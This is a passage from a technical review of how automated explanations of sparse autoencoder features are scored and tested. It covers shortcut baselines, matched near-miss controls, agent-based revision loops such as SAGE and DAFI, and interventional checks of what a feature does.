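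The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction seems reliable, because a fixed version of the original program produced the same marks on all 2,030 stored runs and put the excerpts in the order Neuronpedia recorded.

Other pipelines have similar shortcuts. In silent excerpts of 32 tokens, Delphi always marks the same position, but it marks that position in only 4.3% of firing excerpts. A rule that checks whether this position is marked scores 0.978. Neuronpedia cuts its short excerpts so that the strongest activation is nearly always on the middle token. A simulator that predicts 1 there and 0 everywhere else gets an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations, whatever the explanation.

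### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes a condition for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. Let *f* be the scorer, *e* the explanation and *ẽ* a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. Let *S* be the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves without the explanation or the text. The condition is

score(*f*; *e*) > *S* and score(*f*; *ẽ*) ≤ *S*.

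The first part requires the scorer to beat the shortcuts, and the second requires it to lose that advantage when the explanation is wrong. The stored fuzzing scores fail the first part because the scorer's 0.838 is below the shortcuts' 0.969.

To show that a scorer can meet the condition, Chen built a cleaner set of texts for 49 of the features. Each feature had about five excerpts where it fired, cut so that the strongest activation fell at a random position, and five random excerpts, all 64 tokens long. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it was given the real explanations and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. A baseline using the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194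 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it also depended on the explanation.

Some advantages remained even with the clean texts. A predictor that knew the true average activation of each excerpt, but nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.166. Jev scored higher than this on 34 of the 49 features, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

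### Does the shortcut change any conclusions?

A shortcut may exist without any scorer using it. Chen tested this by giving the silent excerpts the same pattern of marks as the firing ones, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499, or chance. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only −0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare features or SAEs, so it matters more whether the shortcuts change the ranking. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the clean texts and 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. Chen had decided in advance to report harm to the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly larger than the first. It was smaller, so the test did not show harm. When Chen removed the mark shortcuts, a published gap of 0.03 between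 two SAEs changed by only 0.004.

The study therefore doesn't show that published orderings are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are right either, because the ranking test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a middle-token shortcut in about half of the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 attempts.

Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the clean texts for 44 of the 49 features because the excerpts were shorter. The middle-token shortcut could also have explained the difference, so Chen cut the same passages to 17 or 64 tokens, with the peak in the middle or at a random position. Shortening the excerpts raised the score by 0.084, whereas centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. A tester who controlled only for position would have missed the effect of length.

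### Matching members and near-misses

Generated inputs avoid the marking problem because the result depends on the feature's activation, not a scorer's guess. But the feature can respond to an accidental difference between the inputs. If a tester puts every "p.m." phrase in a sentence about sport and every "a.m." phrase in a sentence about breakfast, a feature that fires on sport would pass perfectly as a detector of "p.m."

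Chen proves a limit on how much such a difference can matter. Let *P*₊ and *P*₋ be the distributions of some incidental property, such as length or carrier, among members and near-misses. For any rule *g* that depends only on this property,

balanced accuracy(*g*) ≤ ½ · (1 + TV(*P*₊, *P*₋)),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 90% of near-misses but only 10% of members are long, TV is 0.8 and length alone can separate them with an accuracy of 0.90. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no such rule can do better than chance.

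The simplest way to make them identical is to build each near-miss by editing a member in place. "The match starts at 7 p.m." and "The match starts at 7 a.m." share their carrier, their length in words and the position of the change. Replacing "p.m." with "in the evening" changes the length, so the tester should measure activation at the phrase or compensate elsewhere in the sentence. Each pair then has four possible results:

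| Member | Near-miss | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Silent | The explanation is right about this pair |
| Fires | Fires | The changed part isn't necessary, or the carrier activates the feature |
| Silent | Silent | The explanation overclaims, or the carrier suppresses the feature |
| Silent | Fires | The explanation is wrong about both texts |

Two extra runs resolve the ambiguous rows. The first puts an unrelated phrase into the carrier to check whether the carrier itself activates the feature. The second puts in a phrase from one of the feature's strongest examples to check whether the carrier suppresses the feature.

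### Shuffled explanations and random networks

The tester can easily adapt the shuffled control to generated inputs by running the feature on members generated from other features' explanations, using the same carriers. If the feature fires on 88% of its own members and 1% of the others, the explanation accounts for the difference. If it fires on 60% of the others, it may be responding to the carriers, or to nearly everything.

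A more drastic control is to replace part of the system with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some parts random or nearly random. For 200 features of each SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation and then tried to identify which of 100 excerpts made the feature fire (half did). Their headline accuracy was 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

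The baseline that came closest, with a score of 0.88, was only partly random. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. Its encoder, the part of the SAE that determines when a feature is active, could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues instead froze the encoder's random directions, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This control is more relevant to a test of when features are active, and the trained SAE clearly beat it.

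*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the language model instead, training SAEs on normal and randomised versions of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The fuzzing scores for the two versions were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each token with fresh random noise, so that the model received a different input each time a word was repeated.

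Explanations of random features can be correct despite these results, because a random network still responds differently to different words. For example, one of its features may really fire on the word *small*. Heap and colleagues found that features of the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The score doesn't distinguish between a simple feature and one that reflects something the model has learned.

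Generated inputs might test an explanation better than existing excerpts do. In one randomised model, the active token was "small" in all of a feature's listed examples, but the automatic explanation was "Adjectives describing size", with a further clause about nouns. Excerpts containing "small" fit that explanation well, but generated texts containing "huge" or "narrow" would show whether it is too broad.

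### Units whose behaviour is known

The most direct way to check a test is to run it on a unit whose correct explanation is already known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) provides a benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known explanations. Some are simple programs that reverse a string or replace a letter. Others return a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, or respond to words about a subject such as plants. If a tester leaves the Asia exception out of the explanation, a good test should find overclaims only for Asian countries.

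Even these units are not perfectly reliable. A language model, Vicuna-13B, simulates the units that respond to a subject by returning a number between 0 and 1 for each word. Schwettmann and colleagues checked the units for all 140 subjects with words that people had chosen. The average response was 0.85 to words that belonged to the subject and 0.08 to words from other subjects. A correct explanation could therefore fail on some words that belong because of the unit's errors. Testing first on an ordinary program that fires exactly when a string belongs to a grammar would be cleaner.

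The benchmark mainly evaluates systems that write explanations. The best system in 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, typically because it captured the general behaviour but missed local details. Today's models are much more capable, so that figure is out of date, but exceptions like the one for Asia are still useful for checking whether a test can find small errors.

### Sanity checks for the score

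With a known unit, researchers can also damage a correct explanation on purpose and see whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues do this with two tests. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that the explanation covers, making the explanation too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the explanation covers twice as many, making it too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests.

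Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell:

| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC of activations (as in clarity and CoSy) | 53% | 100% |
| Correlation on top and random excerpts | 88% | 60% |
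| Correlation on all excerpts | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy fails because most features are rare, as in the "stop" example. If a correct explanation covers 0.1% of all texts, broadening it to cover twice as many lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0005 but lowers precision from 1 to 0.5.

Precision doesn't penalize an explanation for being too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining it with recall measured on existing text. F1, which combines the two, falls from 1 to 0.67 whether a perfect explanation loses half its coverage or doubles it.

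### Does strange text count?

Careful matching can still produce texts that nobody would write, such as "The match starts at p.m. 7". If a feature fires on such a text even though its explanation excludes the text, there are good arguments for and against calling the explanation wrong.

The case for ignoring the result is that people write explanations from ordinary text and mostly use them to interpret the same kind of text. Researchers also train SAEs on such text, so an unusual input may produce activations that have little to do with the feature's normal role. The fault would then be in the test's assumptions. Engineers still use the law that a spring's extension is proportional to its load, even though a ton would bend the spring out of shape. An explanation that listed every accidental response to gibberish would also be too long to help anyone.

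A failed test on unnatural text arguably still counts against the explanation, because under the explanation the feature should fire on all and only the inputs described. Strange text is often the only way to separate things that normally occur together, such as reasoning and the word "wait". Unusual inputs also occur in practice, for example when people paste in damaged files or deliberately try to confuse a model. And if testers can dismiss any counterexample as unnatural after seeing it, no result can refute the explanation.

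"Ordinary text" is also hard to define. Van der Ben and colleagues note that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on the Pile because the feature is specific to one kind of text. But simulation scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text. The ten highest-scoring features on each overlapped less than expected by chance.

A failed test is stronger evidence against an explanation that has no stated limits, because the failing input then falls within its claim. The remedy is to state the limits before the test, as in "in grammatical English sentences, a time followed by *p.m.*" A failure on "p.m. 7" then falls outside the claim, but is still worth reporting for anyone who wants to use the explanation more widely.

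When a feature fails to fire on a strange text that fits the explanation, this is only weak evidence that the explanation is too broad, because the strangeness may have kept the feature from firing. Firing on a strange text that doesn't fit is better evidence that the explanation leaves something out, provided that equally strange texts without the suspected phrase don't activate the feature. A tester can measure strangeness by the model's perplexity on each text and report failures separately for texts within and outside the range of ordinary writing.

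## Can failed tests be used to correct the explanation?

Once a tester has ruled out a fault in the test, a failure shows where the explanation is wrong and often how to correct it. The tester can then revise the explanation, generate new texts from the revised version, run the model on them, and repeat. Alhazen uses the same loop to learn under what conditions a program fails.

### What each kind of failure calls for

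An overclaim calls for a narrower rule, and an omission calls for a wider rule or an additional one. The invented test of the "p.m." feature found one fault of each kind. The feature didn't fire when minutes followed a two-digit hour, as in "10:00 p.m.", and it did fire on "pm" without the full stops. The corrected grammar could look like this:

1. Phrase → Time Marker
2. Marker → *p.m.* or *pm*
3. Time → Hour
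4. Time → ShortHour*:*Minute
5. Hour → *1*, *2*, … or *12*
6. ShortHour → *1*, *2*, … or *9*
7. Minute → *00*, *01*, … or *59*

This grammar covers 2 × (12 + 540) = 1,104 phrases. The tester has never tried any of the 540 phrases like "7:30 pm", because the original near-misses put "pm" only after a bare hour. Widening one rule affects every phrase that uses it, so correcting it adds new predictions, and rerunning only the texts that failed before would not be enough to test them.

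### SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automated the loop for SAE features. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) had already used a language model to run experiments on vision models. SAGE divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5:

1. The explainer reads the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations.
2. The designer writes a text that should activate the feature if a given explanation is right.
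3. The analyzer examines the feature's activations on that text.
4. The reviewer chooses one of four verdicts, and the loop continues until it has accepted or rejected every explanation or the turns run out.

| Verdict | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text activates the feature as predicted | The explanation goes into the final description |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail | SAGE drops the explanation |
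| Refine | The prediction is partly right | SAGE revises the explanation and writes a new test |
| Refute | The activations contradict the prediction | SAGE keeps the explanation and tries a different text to find out why |

SAGE can accept several explanations of the same feature, which is useful when a feature has several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) has a similar aim for neurons. It uses several agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate components, then revises the description of each one.

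Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to more than half of its highest activation on the ten excerpts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score from the first section, measured on existing text. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

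| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia → SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia → SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 → 0.40 | 0.66 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.74 |

The gains on new text are large and appear in all 12 layers tested, although the figure for each layer is rough because it comes from ten features. The gains on existing text are much smaller, and one layer of Qwen3-4B had none. Neither score uses near-misses, so the results mainly show that SAGE corrects overclaims.

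SAGE can also accept an explanation on little evidence. Its instructions to the reviewer call for at least two or three tests of each explanation. Even if three tests all succeed, the explanation could still be wrong about up to 63% of such texts, by the calculation that gives the 3/*n* rule for larger samples.

### Searching a tree of revisions

A loop that always revises the latest explanation can keep building on a bad revision for many rounds. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi instead refine explanations with a tree-based method. In a tree, one explanation can have several revisions, and a search can return to an earlier version when a branch stops improving.

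Their explanations consist of separate components, so a revision can in principle change one without changing the others. They report that both this format and the tree-based method improve the quality of explanations.

### Training a model on the activations

SAGE repeats its experiments for every feature. SAEExplainer, the model that He and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses activations to train the model that writes the explanations. The model receives a feature's direction as a vector, which the researchers add to its internal activity at a placeholder in the prompt. It first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's explanations. Training then continues on features it has not seen:

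1. The model writes several candidate explanations of a feature.
2. Another language model writes texts from each candidate.
3. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts reaches.
4. The best candidate becomes the winner of a pair. The loser is the best of the candidates that score lower by at least a set margin.
5. The model trains on these pairs, and the whole procedure runs a second time with the improved model.

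Suppose four candidates score 40, 36, 12 and 0, and the margin is 25%. The candidate with 40 is the winner. The one with 36 is too close, so the one with 12 is the loser. He et al. don't use the worst candidate as the loser because a plausible explanation that fails is more useful to learn from than an obviously bad one.

The training method, direct preference optimization, minimises

−log σ( *β* · log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − *β* · log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)] ).

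Here π(*w*) and π(*l*) are the probabilities the model gives to the winner and the loser, π₀ denotes these probabilities at the start of the round, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was at the start. The constant *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

The score in step 3 is a weak test of an explanation, even though SAEExplainer gets good results on newly written sentences. One text that strongly activates the feature is enough for a high score, even if all the candidate's other texts fail. Like clarity, the score doesn't penalise omissions.

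### Agents that test both sides of the boundary

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, an agent that does use near-misses. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It ranks the competing explanations on seven measures, looks at where the best ones are weakest, and proposes revisions. For one feature, the original explanation was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised versions added that the text is in informal French.

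Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the original competed against four revisions. If all five were equally good and their ranks were independent, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the original ranked first more often than any single revision.

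However, the four revisions of an explanation are probably quite similar, which would make the chance level lower than 80%. If they were practically identical, it would be 50%. The results for Gemini and Claude may therefore reflect a real improvement, but comparing the original directly with the final version would provide much better evidence.

Liu and colleagues built an agent called DAFI, which scores an explanation of a feature's inputs by two shares. Act is the share of texts written to fit the explanation that activate the feature, and Bnd is the share of near-misses that don't. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

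Input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

Both shares must reach 0.8 for the explanation to pass. If either doesn't, DAFI makes the smallest change that its evidence supports, repeats only the affected tests, and continues for up to ten rounds. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's Input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. DAFI's explanations scored 82.1% before revision, so revision accounts for about 9 points of the 13-point difference. SAGE was also at a disadvantage because it was not designed to maximise this score.

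When an explanation overclaims, DAFI narrows it to the pattern that actually activated the feature. When near-misses activate the feature, DAFI adds explicit exclusions to the explanation and writes harder near-misses, which is a less convincing repair. Suppose the explanation is "cats" and the feature also fires on "lion". Changing the explanation to "cats, but not lions" would be a mistake whether or not "cats" was meant to include lions. If it was, the explanation was right and "lion" was not a near-miss. If it wasn't, the explanation omits lions and should be widened.

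DAFI can better find omissions far from the explanation by putting each token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and checking which ones activate the feature. This could reveal that the "clothing" feature also fires on "Ernest". Liu and colleagues give two examples in which this method found activating tokens or contexts that the available corpus examples lacked. The method can't find patterns that depend on a longer context than the template provides. Explanations that started from its results reached a slightly lower final score than those that started from Neuronpedia's examples (88.5% against 91.4%).

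Lessons from one feature can also help with others. DAFI saves successful repairs as written advice. Advice from Gemma raised DAFI's Input score on 100 features of a Qwen model from 75.3% to 80.5%.

### Where agents go wrong

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten agents run such experiments. The task is the reverse of explaining a feature. An agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the feature that represents it best among 131,072 candidates. It can write any number of test texts and see how strongly each candidate activates on them. Every agent attempted each of the 20 concepts three times.

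Kimi K3 had the best overall score, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for reference features chosen by experts. Much of the gap comes from a test of whether the feature can change what the model writes. Kimi K3 scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts about the concept from near-misses and unrelated texts, and the experts' features scored 98.9.

The agents were good at designing near-misses. While searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.9 on sentences about cats. The agent then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", which reached 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which reached 24.5. It correctly concluded that the candidate detects the letters "cat" and rejected it.

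They were less reliable at interpreting the results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that reached an activation of 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this activation as negligible in its report.

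These mistakes are easy to prevent when explaining a feature. A program can compare each activation with a fixed threshold and record the overclaims and omissions, so the language model only has to write the tests and propose revisions.

### An agent that did no better than the standard pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne also gave an agent tools for testing explanations, including matched pairs and texts designed to break the current explanation. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain features of Gemma-2-2B. They compared its explanations with Delphi's and the experts' for the 27 features mentioned in the first section, using detection, fuzzing and a third score that compares numerical representations of the explanation and the excerpts:

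| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the gap, because the experts' figure is for detection only and the other two are averages. The experts' average was 16 points below Delphi's, not 26.

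The agent's weaknesses may partly explain these results, but they can't explain why the experts scored even lower. The agent forgot earlier findings during long runs and sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. For one feature, it spent 45 attempts in a row rewording its explanation to gain two percentage points, without running any more experiments. A stronger model might have done better.

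Another possibility is that many features have no short, true explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the features by how much of their total activation came from a single token. The best score among the three methods averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the least concentrated ones. All three methods did worse on the second group, but better explanations may still exist. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) found that agents that ran experiments predicted difficult features 7.7% more accurately than current methods. The agents also found meanings for some features that had seemed opaque, including one that responds to conceptual parallelism.

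The results on the most concentrated features are also evidence that the scores are at fault. These features should be the easiest to explain briefly, and both automated methods averaged about 90% on them, but the experts averaged only 70%. Complicated features can't be the reason for this gap, though there were only five features in this group. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the scoring model had trouble applying explanations with careful qualifications. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its explanations also became more like Delphi's, because that style scored better.

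SAGE's results support the same conclusion, since its revisions improved accuracy much more on new text than on existing text. Parkhamchuk and Payne's scores all use existing text, so they could easily miss a similar improvement. The result therefore seems best explained mostly by the weakness of the scores and partly by the agent's own faults. A direct test would be to generate members and near-misses from all three sets of explanations and run the model on them.

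### When every counterexample becomes an exception

When a new text contradicts an explanation, the easiest correction is to add an exception for it. An explanation corrected this way fits every text tested so far, but it may be of almost no use in predicting how the feature will respond to the next one.

In the "p.m." example, the feature failed to fire on 24 texts with minutes. Suppose these contained 24 different phrases, and the tester added each one to the original grammar as an exception, such as "except 12:38 p.m." The revised explanation would be right about all 200 members in the test. But the original grammar wrongly covers 3 × 60 = 180 phrases, so 156 errors would remain. If every phrase is equally likely, precision would rise only from 552/732, or 0.75, to 552/708, or 0.78. Limiting the hour to one digit when minutes follow would remove all 180 errors.

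It helps to shrink a counterexample and look for similar failures before revising the explanation, because a failure on "12:38 p.m." alone suggests an exception, while failures on every phrase with a two-digit hour and minutes suggest a rule.

Some of SAGE's explanations seem to have been patched. One describes a feature that responds to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to plurals, other German city names ending in "-stadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

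The list may be accurate, because some features do respond to a handful of words. But the last three words share the letters "mst" followed by "r" or "a", so "Halmstad" and "hamstrung" are worth testing. If the feature fires on them, it responds to a more general pattern than the list covers.

### Fresh samples, shorter explanations and a stopping rule

The first protection against patching is to calculate the final score on texts that were not used in the revisions. This matters even if nobody adds exceptions. Suppose an agent writes ten versions of an explanation, each correct for 80% of the texts it covers, and tests each version on ten texts. The best score will average about 97%, purely because the agent chose the luckiest version. On a fresh set of texts, that version would average 80% again.

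DAFI keeps the version from its best round along with that round's scores, so some of its improvement may be luck of this kind. However, fresh texts from the same language model don't help with the kinds of member that the model tends to leave out.

A penalty on length discourages exceptions directly. The scores that SAGE, FeatureExplainer and DAFI use have no such penalty. One way to set it is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that gives the shortest complete account of the results, including its own errors. Naming one of the 720 phrases with minutes takes log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits, and choosing the highest hour that minutes can follow takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. The three versions then compare like this:

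| Version | Added to the explanation | Failures left to list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grammar | 0 bits | 24 × 9.5 = 228 bits | 228 bits |
| With 24 exceptions | 24 × 9.5 = 228 bits | 0 bits | 228 bits |
| With a limit on the hour | 3.6 bits | 0 bits | 3.6 bits |

An exception adds exactly as much length to the explanation as it removes from the record of failures, so adding it gains nothing. A rule is worthwhile if it accounts for several failures at once. The principle still allows a list of alternatives when the feature really responds to one, because an alternative such as "Ernest" is worth including if it accounts for enough texts. The principle works best with a formal notation, since the length of an English explanation depends heavily on its wording.

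A stopping rule keeps an agent from making a good explanation worse by continuing to revise it. FeatureExplainer stops early when the top explanation stays the same, its average rank hardly improves, and new controls produce no more counterexamples. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say most improvements come in the first one or two rounds. DAFI stops once an explanation passes, but a passing explanation can still be wrong about a fifth of the texts on each side of the boundary.

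Keeping the highest-scoring version, as DAFI does, is useful only if the score is sound. With Parkhamchuk and Payne's scores, this approach would have kept "The phrase 'so far'" and discarded the expert's more complete explanation. A tester could set a limit on revisions in advance, stop sooner if a new batch of members and near-misses reveals no new kind of failure, and then run the final test once. If the explanation fails and the tester revises it again, the texts from that test are no longer fresh, so the next final test needs new texts, and more of them, as in Angluin's method for testing a series of descriptions.

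## Does knowing when a feature fires show what it does?

An explanation such as "a time followed by *p.m.*" predicts when a feature fires. Input tests check this prediction by measuring the feature's activation, not what the model does afterwards. They therefore can't support a further claim that people often read into the explanation, that the model uses the feature to represent such times when it produces the next token.

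A feature affects the output only if later layers respond to its direction. If none do, removing the feature would change nothing, even if it passed every input test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore sets different standards of evidence. A description of when a feature fires must predict its activation on unseen positive and negative examples. A claim about the feature's role in the model needs an intervention showing that changing the feature produces the predicted change in behaviour.

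### Features that fit a grammar but have no effect

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on text generated from grammars, so the researchers knew what the models had to track. One grammar produces arithmetic with each operator before its operands, as in "+ 3 × 2 4". After "+ 3 ×", the sequence needs two more expressions to be complete.

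Menon and colleagues studied an SAE feature that fired exactly when a sequence needed one more expression. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, fixing it at a high value should make the model stop too early. They took four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum. In all 12 cases the model wrote exactly the number of expressions needed. In a simple fragment of English, another feature fired only on adjectives, but fixing its value had essentially no effect on the parts of speech the model wrote or on how often its sentences were grammatical.

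The arithmetic model must keep count somehow, since it finished every sequence correctly. It may store the count in several places, so that changing one feature makes no difference. Similarly, in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing one unit that separates function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. A null result for one feature therefore shows that the model can work without that feature, but the model may still use the same information from elsewhere.

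### Interchange interventions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests whether a model uses a neuron by copying the neuron's value from one run into another, which is called an interchange intervention. Suppose that a neuron's explanation is "years", and that the model always completes "The year after *Y* is" correctly:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation at a chosen token.
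2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation at that token with the recorded value.
3. Let the rest of the run continue normally and read the answer.

If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task. In general, for a base input *b* and a source input *s*, the claim is that

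answer(*b*, with *a* set to *a*(*s*)) = answer(*s*),

where *a*(*s*) is the neuron's activation on the source. The share of input pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. The model has to perform the task perfectly without any intervention, because otherwise a wrong answer could just be the model's own mistake.

The paper applied this test to explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 generated in 2023. It covered explanations about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting miles, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. A single neuron is unlikely to represent a whole concept, so the test swapped groups of neurons. It chose the groups by the score of the relevant GPT-4 explanation, at random, or by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant tokens in the test inputs.

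On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they beat random neurons but did much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. The paper found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns early explanations of single neurons. Accurate information about when neurons fire did help to find the ones that mattered, at least in groups of hundreds. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-4's explanations may have failed this test partly because they were often wrong about when the neurons fired.

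### Faithfulness by steering

Researchers can also steer the model, which means setting a feature to an artificial value while the model writes. Puri and colleagues use this to measure what they call faithfulness. The model continues random texts while a program multiplies the feature's activation by various factors, including zero, which removes the feature. For SAE features, which are usually silent, the program scales the highest activation seen in ordinary text instead. A language model then judges which continuations express the described concept. The score is

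faithfulness = max(*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀),

where *R*₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is removed, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share at any factor. If the shares are 2% and 20%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18.

The scores were low even where clarity, the test on newly written inputs, was fairly high:

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Faithfulness |
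|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| SAE features (16,000) | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SAE features (16,000) | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Better descriptions of the inputs didn't improve faithfulness. When Puri and colleagues put 20 worked examples in the explaining model's prompt instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16.

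A low score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. Suppose a feature fires on opening brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely later. The description "opening brackets" correctly identifies the inputs, and the model uses the feature, but steering the feature wouldn't produce more opening brackets. Puri and colleagues also note that the score can't properly account for features that suppress a concept.

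Steering experiments also need a control, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. Tan and colleagues compare each feature with a random direction of the same size. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) changed single SAE features while models answered multiple-choice questions. The selected features corrected about 0.19% of answers that had been wrong, about 0.13 percentage points more than random features did, so the effect was probably real but very small.

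### Describing a feature by its outputs

It makes sense to base an explanation of what a feature does on the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. VocabProj finds the tokens that the feature most directly promotes or suppresses by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. GPT-4o mini then describes the tokens found by each method.

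One of their features fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes words about war. The two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

They tested each description twice. It passed the input test if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five unrelated ones. For the output test, the model continued prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the feature, and then again for each of two random features. A judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for two of the sets of SAE features:

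| Description based on | Llama-3.1-8B: input | Llama-3.1-8B: output | GPT-2 Small: input | GPT-2 Small: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| VocabProj | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| TokenChange | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three combined | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

In these two sets, descriptions based on outputs were much worse at predicting inputs and hardly better at predicting outputs. Their advantage on outputs was clearer in the paper's main comparison, where the two approaches often differed by 15% to 30%. The most consistent finding is that combining the sources helps, which suggests that a feature's inputs and outputs provide different information.

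Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of input and output descriptions by hand, all of which had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise distinguishes features whose related tokens appear in their inputs from those whose related tokens appear in what the model writes. The second group was much better for steering.

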